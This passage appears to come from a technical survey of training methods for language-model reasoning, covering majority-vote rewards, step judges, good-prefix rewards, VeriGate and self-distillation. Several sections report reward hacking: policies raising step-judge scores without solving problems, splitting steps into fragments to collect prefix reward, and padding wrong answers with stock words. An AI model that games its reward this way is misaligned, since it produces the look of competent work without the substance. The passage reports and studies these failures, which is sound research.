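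The collapse can also spread across problems. According to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), reinforcing an answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, a Qwen model trained on science problems began answering 0 to unrelated questions. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all the rollouts agreed, each received the full reward.

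In the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, voting could help on small sets of problems, but long training on large sets failed. One study tested several rewards based on the model's own outputs, and all led to collapse by roughly 1,000 steps. In one of its voting runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable, yet average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when the policy becomes more consistent on problems it already solved most of the time.

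A little outside checking helps considerably. *JURY-RL* rewards the majority answer only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the proof fails, a fallback reward penalizes the majority answer and preserves differences among the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that this method averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks for one model, compared with 35.56 for true rewards. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even a tool-based checker that was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it approved an answer improved on plain voting when its verdicts were used to adjust the weight of each vote, though using them to discard answers did harm.

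### The reliance on Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A method that works in these studies may depend on behaviors specific to Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one based on majority votes and the other on a single training example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve models from other families.

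Contamination makes results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 especially uncertain. It also affects comparisons between good and bad rewards, because if any reward can bring out memorized answers, a faulty verifier will seem less harmful than it would be on new problems. Freshly generated problems, such as Egashira and colleagues' sums, avoid this, as do tests newer than the model.

Training a second copy of a model with random rewards gives a baseline for measuring how much checking the answers contributes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards for correct answers and 21.4 points when trained with random rewards, so 7.7 points of the gain can be credited to checking the answers.

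## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Scoring each step of a rollout separately provides more information than scoring only the final answer. A step judge, usually called a process reward model, gives a 20-step solution 20 scores instead of one bit. But step judges are language models trained to predict whether a step is good, and their scores are less reliable than a comparison with an answer key.

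### Cutting and labelling a solution

A program has to divide the rollout into steps before the judge can score them. One method splits the text at blank lines. Another has the policy number its steps and splits at the numbers. The steps can be very small. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan et al., 2025) split at blank lines and got about 250 steps per solution.

The best-known early step labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solution as right, wrong or neutral, up to the first error. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of them are wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the judge trained on these labels to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train a policy.

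*Math-Shepherd*, published soon after, replaced the annotators with sampling. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. The step's label is either the fraction of completions that do, or 1 if any does and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 2 × 3, seven of eight completions might reach 11 after the step "2 × 3 is 6", for a label of 7/8 under the first rule. After "5 + 2 is 7", one of eight might still reach 11 by correcting the mistake. That wrong step would be labeled 1/8 under the first rule but 1 under the second.

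The opposite error, labeling a correct step as wrong, becomes more common in long problems. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and has 39 steps left after a correct first step, all eight completions will fail 88% of the time, and the correct step will get a 0. A sampled label therefore depends on both whether the step is right and whether the model can finish the problem.

These early judges output only a score. Many newer ones write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, as Xu and colleagues describe. Some methods also no longer rely on a judge trained once on a fixed dataset. PRIME derives step rewards from final-answer labels, and TANGO trains the judge alongside the policy. Fixed judges remain in use because they take little compute to run. Several 2026 experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 2025 judge that gives each step a single score.

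### Turning step scores into advantages

The simplest method combines a rollout's step scores into one reward, such as their product or minimum, and then runs GRPO as usual. This can rank rollouts that all failed, but every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage, wherever the error was. A product also depends on the number of steps. Five steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, while twenty have a product of 0.36.

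Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, keep the steps separate. Each token's advantage depends on the sum of the scores from its own step to the end of the rollout:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

r is the judge's score for step k of rollout i, S is the number of steps in that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step in the group. Summing over later steps gives credit to a step that looks doubtful if good steps follow it. The table shows the calculation for two invented rollouts that both end in a wrong answer.

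| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A, score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rollout A, advantage | +1.97 | +0.66 | −0.66 | −0.95 |
| Rollout B, score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rollout B, advantage | +0.95 | −0.36 | −0.66 | −0.95 |

With outcome rewards, all eight advantages would be zero. But if the judge gave every step 0.5, summing the scores would give the first steps advantages of +1.34 and the last −1.34, only because fewer scores remain to be added near the end. Xu and colleagues tried a version that subtracts the average from each score before summing, so equal scores produce no update.

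### How step errors add up

If a judge is right on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it will mark every step of a correct 20-step solution as correct only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In the other 64% of cases, it flags at least one good step, and a reward based on the lowest step score then penalizes the whole solution.

Actual judges are less accurate than that. Xu and colleagues trained a model to judge its own steps. Measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, it accepted 85% of correct steps and rejected 57% of wrong ones. On a measure that balances the two rates, it did slightly better on average than seven separate judges, even though the researchers tuned each judge's threshold on the test data. Only about a fifth of the steps were wrong, so roughly half of the steps it rejected were correct.

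The model's J is therefore 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.42, which would mostly slow learning if the errors were random. However, Gupta and Joshi classify the failures of step judges during training as exploitable errors, and note that a fixed judge becomes less accurate as training proceeds. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on step scores alone. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy on AIME problems stayed below 4%.

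### Rewarding the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge only to find the first wrong step. That task has a definite answer, so a benchmark can measure how well a judge does it. There is no comparable standard for whether a good step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.9.

The method consults the judge only when the final answer is wrong. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error and gives the steps before it, the good prefix, half the reward of a correct solution:

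$$A_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \bar R, \qquad R_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is right} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is wrong and token } t \text{ is in the good prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The baseline is R averaged within each rollout and then over the group. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, which could become extreme with these rewards.

In a sample of 3,000 wrong rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. If every rollout in a group is wrong and matches that average, and the steps are equally long, the baseline is 0.17. Tokens in the prefix then get an advantage of +0.33 and later tokens get −0.17, whereas GRPO would give them all zero. If six of eight rollouts are right, the baseline rises to 0.79. The prefix of a wrong rollout then gets −0.29 and the later steps get −0.79, so the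 update still discourages the prefix, but less than the steps after it. For an instruction-tuned policy, Liu and colleagues got better results by raising negative prefix advantages to zero.

One experiment tested whether these prefixes are worth keeping by having a policy continue from them on 30 AIME problems. On eight problems, all 32 ordinary attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. The comparison is biased towards the prefixes because the policy could make up to 1,024 continuations (32 from each of up to 32 prefixes), compared with 32 ordinary attempts.

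The judge often misplaces the error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with human labels, it found the exact step 63.2% of the time. It flagged a step too early in 25.0% of cases and too late in 7.3%, and it found no error in the remaining 4.5%, for which the method gives no reward. Liu and colleagues regard only late detection as harmful, since it rewards a wrong step. But early detection is also harmful when every rollout in a group is wrong, because the correct steps after the premature flag get a negative advantage, whereas GRPO would have given them an advantage of zero.

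The policy also learned to exploit the reward by splitting long steps into short ones. A long step that contains an error earns nothing, but if it is split, the short steps before the error earn the reward. The number of steps grew rapidly during training. Liu and colleagues countered this by giving no reward for the last part of each prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement. This kept the number of steps much lower and improved accuracy.

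The table gives mean@16, the average accuracy over 16 tries per problem, across eight mathematics benchmarks. The two middle columns show earlier methods that also use step judgements but turn them into a single reward for the whole rollout.

| Policy | GRPO | Average step score added to outcome reward | Wrong rollouts rewarded by share of correct steps | Good prefix rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
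| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The gains over GRPO are small (1.4 to 1.9 points) but appear in all three policies, and the judge made each training step only about 10% slower. The single-reward methods mostly did worse than GRPO, which suggests that the reward's position in the rollout matters. Prefix rewards also raised pass@128, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 tries, by 2.5 to 6.6 points, likely because they preserve promising approaches that happened to fail, while outcome rewards concentrate the policy on the approaches that succeeded.

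### Two theories of what the steps are worth

Liu and colleagues also proved that prefix rewards can reduce an exponential cost to a nearly linear one. They model a problem as a tree with H steps, two options at each step and a single path to the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random, so it finds the path with probability 2⁻ᴴ. Under an outcome reward it learns nothing until then, which takes about a million rollouts on average when H is 20. Under a prefix reward, half of the first rollouts take the right first step, and the update reinforces it. Once that step is reliable, half of the rollouts take the right second step, and so on. The expected numbers of rollouts needed for a success rate of 1−ε satisfy

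$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{outcome}}] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{prefix}}] \le O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and α the reward for a prefix.

The gap is so large partly because the policy starts with only a 50% chance of getting each step right. A policy that gets 90% of steps right needs only about eight rollouts for its first success on 20 steps, and 68 on 40 steps, so a prefix reward would save far fewer rollouts. The proof also assumes that the judge finds the first error exactly. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, the twentieth step of a correct prefix would receive the reward only 36% of the time, and reinforcing that step would take nearly three times as many rollouts.

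The tree model also assumes that a correct step is one that leads to the answer. In a real derivation, a step can be true but useless, and a judge that looks for errors would still reward it. The model also assumes that each point in the tree has its own probabilities, so the policy cannot transfer a skill from easier problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments with short problems show that such transfer can get training started without a step judge.

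A separate line of theory concerns how much a learner gains from seeing full correct solutions instead of only final answers. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider an unknown rule that generates one token at a time for T steps. The learner must predict the last token for new inputs. Its training examples contain either the last token alone or all T tokens.

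When training uses full chains, the number of examples needed does not depend on the chain length T, as long as the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of functions can fit. The best earlier bound grew with the logarithm of T. When training uses only final answers, the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the set of rules.

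The benefit of seeing the steps is at most linear in T here but exponential in the tree example, because the two theorems measure different quantities. Hanneke and colleagues' learner always receives the right answer and has unlimited computation. A policy trained on outcome rewards learns only whether its own answer was right, so it must first find a right one. Their theorem also assumes that every chain is correct, so it gives no guarantee about learning from a judge's noisy scores.

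### When the policy judges its own steps

A separate judge takes extra memory and does not adapt to the policy. Xu and colleagues instead trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique and a verdict of 1 or 0 after each of its reasoning steps. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and, separately, final verdicts that matched the answer's correctness.

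Xu and colleagues also tried using the verdicts as step rewards. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@1 (accuracy on a single try) rose by 1.2 points to 49.6%, while pass@8 fell by 0.5 points to 67.1%. They did not consider this a robust gain. Most of the rise in pass@1 came from the two smallest benchmarks, with 30 and 83 problems, where pass@1 rose by 2.5 and 3.7 points. On the three larger ones, it changed by −0.3, −0.6 and +0.9 points. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

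Inaccurate verdicts may explain the weak result, since the model approved 43% of its wrong steps. A model that makes a mistake because of a misconception is likely to approve the mistaken step. The policy can also raise this reward by approving more steps, although the separate reward for an accurate final verdict discourages that.

### Step scores as the whole reward or as a fallback

Agrawal and colleagues tested replacing the answer check entirely with step scores. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, one with outcome rewards and the other with the product of its step scores as the only reward. The copy trained with outcome rewards scored 71.1% on GSM8K, while the copy trained with step scores scored 31.2%. Wrong answers with high step scores tended to be longer and to repeat certain stock words. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards led to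 results only 0.3 points apart.

The damage also depended on the judge. The policy reached 36.2% on MATH-500 with scores from the older Math-Shepherd judge and 14.2% with scores from the Qwen judge. Agrawal and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd as the weaker judge, so accuracy alone did not determine how much harm the step scores caused. As with faulty verifiers, it may matter more whether the policy can find an error to exploit.

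VeriGate gives the answer check priority over step scores. It trains with ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong rollouts, and its gate switches to the advantages based on summed step scores when every rollout is wrong. The second case is common, since the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems. To separate the effects of the gate and the summed scores, Agrawal and colleagues trained the small policy with each combination of the two.

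| Reward for the 1.5B policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, only if all rollouts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Summed step scores, always | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Summed step scores, only if all rollouts fail (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The gate prevented nearly all of the damage from the product reward. Summing the scores step by step, without a gate, also limited the damage. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the normalization, like GRPO's, cancels any shift or rescaling shared by all the sums in a group, which may be one reason. The proof does not cover a rollout that raises its own sums by adding more approved steps, so a policy could still benefit from splitting its reasoning into smaller steps.

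With the small policy, VeriGate raised average accuracy over GRPO by only 3.0 points, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and most of that gain came from the AMC contest, which has 83 problems. The 20% improvement that Agrawal and colleagues report is an average of the relative gains on six benchmarks. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without a step judge, averaged 26.6% and scored higher than VeriGate on MATH-500, with 44.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the average rose by 1.6 points, and the gain on AIME was one more problem solved out of 30.

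The gate consults the judge on the problems where the judge's scores are probably least reliable. The Qwen judge's scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500, but many right solutions scored low on a harder set. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two kinds of step reward on problems that the small policy had failed in every attempt after an epoch of GRPO. The policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the Qwen judge used in training and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while the policy trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14. By Math-Shepherd's scores, VeriGate had improved the reasoning more, but both policies still got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

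## Distillation from a teacher's token probabilities

A step judge needs its own training and gives one score per step. Distillation trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities, which gives a signal for every token. This requires a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

### The loss for one token

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens v, it is

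$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence averages the log ratio of P to Q over all tokens, weighting each token by its probability under P. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The forward KL divergence uses the teacher's distribution as P and the student's as Q, and the reverse KL divergence swaps them.

Suppose a solution to 5 + 2 × 3 can start with one of three tokens. The last two columns show how strongly a training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down.

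| First token | Student | Teacher | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 60% | 10% | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| "2" | 30% | 80% | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| "First" | 10% | 10% | 0 | +0.08 |

The forward KL divergence is 0.61 and the reverse KL divergence is 0.78. Under forward KL, the push on each token's logit is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. A gradient step of size 1 raises the student's probability of opening with "2" from 30% to 52% under forward KL and to 54% under reverse KL.

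The two versions differ much more for tokens that the student rarely writes. If the student gave "2" a probability of 1% and "5" a probability of 89%, the push on "2" would be +0.79 under forward KL but only +0.06 under reverse KL. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so, like outcome rewards, it does little to reinforce a good continuation that the student rarely writes.

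Another method saves memory by scoring only the token that the student wrote. The token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is −1.79 for "5" and +0.98 for "2" in the table. Averaged over many samples, these advantages give the same pushes as reverse KL. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (*Self-Distilled Reasoner*, 2026) compared this method with matching the full distribution on Qwen3-4B. The model solved 84.1% of AIME 2025 problems within eight tries with full-distribution matching, compared with 82.1% with the single-token method, but matching the full distribution took more memory.

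### Whose text the teacher scores

The loss for a whole solution adds up the divergence at every token, so it depends on which text the teacher and student are reading. In ordinary distillation, the text comes from the teacher or from a fixed set of solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

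Here x is the problem, y the student's rollout, and D a divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's.

A competent teacher's text rarely includes the student's mistakes, so it provides little signal about how to continue after one. These mistakes are common in multi-step reasoning. A student that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake in 65% of its rollouts. When the teacher scores the student's own rollouts, it assigns probabilities to the tokens that follow these mistakes.

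In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared training on successful solutions written by the teacher with training on the student's own text. On a set of programming problems, the first method reached 42.7% accuracy and the second reached 48.8%. The first method also needed twice as much generated text and lowered the model's average score on other tasks slightly more.

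### One model as student and teacher

A separate teacher has to be a better model than the student. Self-distillation avoids that requirement by giving a copy of the student extra information, often called privileged information because the student never receives it. One round has four steps:

1. The student receives the problem and writes a rollout.
2. A program builds a second prompt, which contains the problem and the extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message.
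3. The program appends the student's rollout to the second prompt and runs the same model over it once. The model writes nothing new. It only assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position of the existing rollout.
4. The program computes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities and updates the student to reduce it. It holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, since the update could otherwise reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the extra information.

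Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The feedback contained no corrected program, but adding it to the prompt changed the model's probabilities mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) gives the teacher extra information from the training process. If another rollout for the same problem succeeded, the teacher receives it as a sample solution. The teacher can also receive the output of a failed program, such as a runtime error. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that the verifier has confirmed only the final answer of a successful rollout, so the sample solution may contain redundant steps or mistakes that the model later corrected.

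Zhao and colleagues' method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution from the dataset. The teacher remains a copy of the model as it was before OPSD training. Their experiments used Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or use thinking mode to write a long exploratory passage first. The student wrote its rollouts without thinking mode, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode.

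### Gains over GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, using Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions. GRPO did better on biology with both models.

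On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. Error messages and sample solutions each helped. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with sample solutions alone and 48.3% with both. In another test, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each rollout, so that every token received the same value. This version still outperformed GRPO, so part of the gain came from the information in the feedback rather than from giving tokens different values.

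Feedback also provides a signal when every rollout fails. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming problems that the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time even when given 64 attempts, and trained on one problem at a time. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. GRPO could not have learned anything before the first success.

SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. It outperformed GRPO by a large margin on the bigger Qwen3 models and by a small margin on the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods, with a 90% weight on GRPO's advantage estimates, considerably improved on SDPO alone for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but did slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter model.

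OPSD's gains over GRPO were largest for the smallest model. The table gives average accuracy over 12 tries per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, three contests with 30 problems each.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, best score | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

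For the two larger models, OPSD's best scores were less than a point above GRPO's best, but its scores after 100 steps were below GRPO's best. However, OPSD used much less compute. It generated one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000. On Qwen3-1.7B, more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in rewards within 100 steps.

A more serious problem with SDPO's programming result is that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, withholding only some of the test cases for each. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with half the problems held out. After 200 steps, GRPO raised accuracy on the unseen problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points across three models, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs for each training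 problem, which is consistent with memorization.

Science questions showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B reached about the same average accuracy with SDPO and GRPO on the subject it trained on. But SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point.

### A signal per token may not be about correctness

Distillation indicates how to change the student's probabilities at every token, whereas an outcome reward provides at most one bit per rollout. But the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's for many reasons, only some of which relate to whether the reasoning is correct.

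Writing style is one such reason. Zhao and colleagues divided the tokens into mathematical terms, connectives typical of reasoning and everything else. A small set of stylistic tokens had much higher divergence than the mathematical ones and could dominate the loss. They therefore capped each candidate token's contribution, which prevented accuracy from collapsing on the smallest model. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), Du, Xie and colleagues had the teacher continue writing from the points of greatest disagreement. The continuations revealed the hidden solution more often than they gave hints that a student could use on other problems.

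Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the solution given to OPSD's teacher matters. They gave the teacher the right solution, a solution to a different problem, or no solution, with its thinking mode on or off. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three contests when it answered with thinking mode off. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

| Information given to the teacher | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher without thinking mode |
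|---|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

Accuracy rose only when the teacher was in thinking mode, and it rose most when the teacher was not given a solution. The students had learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off, and many of their rollouts contained an end-of-thinking marker with no matching start marker. Training the model to imitate the dataset's solutions gave 50.0%, more than any version of OPSD. When the students answered in thinking mode, as in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, all six versions scored between 64.5% and 65.3%, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model.

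Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found the same pattern at three model sizes in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. Teachers that received only the problem often matched or outperformed teachers that also received the solution. These results don't show that all feedback is useless. SDPO's teachers, for example, received error messages about the student's own program, and a solution to an unrelated problem can't provide that information.

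Theory gives a condition under which distillation would optimize correctness. Adhinarta and colleagues consider an ideal teacher that raises the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The teacher's probability is the student's multiplied by exp(R/β)/Z, where R is the reward, 1 or 0, β sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and Z makes them sum to one. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is therefore R/β − log Z. The constant log Z has no effect on the expected gradient, just as a baseline has none. The remaining term is R/β, so reducing the reverse KL divergence changes the policy in the same direction as maximizing the expected reward. The same holds for forward KL.

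A self-teacher given only one solution may be far from this ideal. If its prompt contains "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11", it may assign a low probability to an equally correct rollout that opens with "3 × 2". Adhinarta and colleagues cite *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026), which found that self-teachers strongly favour the solution they receive and do not reliably distinguish the student's right rollouts from its wrong ones. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) examines whether the teacher's scores point to the errors within a rollout.

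Adhinarta and colleagues compared real updates with the ideal by measuring the cosine similarity between each method's gradient and a GRPO gradient on held-out problems. A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and a negative value means that a small enough step would lower the expected reward. For mathematics on Qwen3-8B, GRPO's gradient had a similarity of +0.118, while the six versions of OPSD had similarities between −0.172 and −0.157. The self-distillation gradients were also far less noisy, with a measure of noise relative to signal of at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. Self-distillation reduced the gradient variance but introduced a bias that more rollouts would not remove.

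The measurement describes only the first small step of training. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative similarity but still raised accuracy with thinking mode off by 14 to 25 points. On Olmo, the similarities for GRPO and OPSD were both too close to zero to distinguish.

### How a solution can make the student overconfident

Self-distillation has also lowered accuracy, most clearly on mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that normally reasons at length. GRPO raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions reduced that accuracy by about 40% of its initial value.

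Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the model expressing less uncertainty. They had the untrained model solve 100 problems with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its exploratory reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
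| Response written earlier with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution in its prompt, the model wrote much less and used about a third as many uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens. That makes sense, since it already had the answer. A student without the answer may need those words, because "wait" often introduces a check that catches a mistake.

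In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the model to imitate 800 correct responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the responses had been written without help, and to 20.2% when they had been written with the full solution. The responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the larger drop could be due to their length rather than to how little doubt they expressed. A second experiment tested the ten words more directly by running GRPO and giving them a negative advantage even in correct rollouts. Accuracy fell and responses became shorter, though the effect was weaker than with SDPO. Penalizing the words is therefore enough to cause some harm, but it may not explain all the harm from self-distillation.

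*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) isolated the role of the solution by training Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, in three ways and comparing the results with the untrained model. The scores are averages over the same three contests.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as teacher, problem only | 39.2% |
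| Qwen3-8B as teacher, with solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student as teacher, with solution | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher raised the student's scores when it was not given the solution, but lowered them when it was. Self-distillation with solutions also lowered the scores of four other thinking models, by 0.8 to 5.7 points.

The token scores suggest how this happens. In one rollout that reached the correct answer, the word "but" got an advantage of −12.70, so the teacher with the solution gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with this kind of teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. After training with the teacher that received only the problem, the rate was 3.79.

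The harm appeared mainly when the models could reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 or more, they mostly fell behind. Training used rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens, but that alone can't explain the loss, since the teacher without solutions used the same limit. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that suppressing these words caused the drop in accuracy.

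Much of the apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues' gains comes from whether the student used thinking mode during training. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on rollouts written without thinking mode, its accuracy in thinking mode barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%. Training on rollouts written in thinking mode lowered that accuracy to 53.2%.

SDPO's performance also depends on how varied the problems are. Kim and colleagues found that it quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. The chemistry questions on which SDPO did well consist of only six main types. A short, confident method can work on a familiar type of question, but new contest problems more often require the model to notice that an approach has failed.

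### Bias that the student cannot remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They observed that a model trained with OPSD began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one case it calculated an answer, wrote that the reference solution gave a different one, and started over. These references became more common as training continued, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

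Their analysis starts from the fact that a problem can have several valid solutions. Suppose that there are two, A and B, and that they begin differently. Given solution A, the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to A's first token and 10% to B's. Given solution B, it does the reverse. A student that receives neither can do no better than 50% for each, which leaves a forward KL divergence of 0.37. In general, the loss splits into two parts:

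$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t;\, R \mid X,\, Y_{<t})$$

R is the privileged information. L* measures how far the student is from the teacher's average over all possible solutions, and training can reduce it to zero. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the particular solution it received. The student cannot legitimately reduce this term.

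The second term doesn't change the expected gradient, because the pushes toward A and B cancel on average. But the dataset usually contains only one solution per problem. If that solution is A, every update for the problem pushes toward A, and the student can lower its loss by memorizing which solution belongs to which problem. Yang and colleagues argue that this memorization dominates once the student has learned what the solutions have in common. The theorem proves only that a gap remains, not that accuracy must fall.

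The explanation also predicts little harm if the solution hardly affects the teacher's probabilities. Adhinarta and colleagues saw hardly any effect in a sample rollout from a Qwen3-8B student with thinking mode off. Kaur and colleagues, whose students used thinking mode, saw large effects on words such as "but". The strength of the bias therefore seems to depend on the kind of rollout as well as the information given to the teacher.

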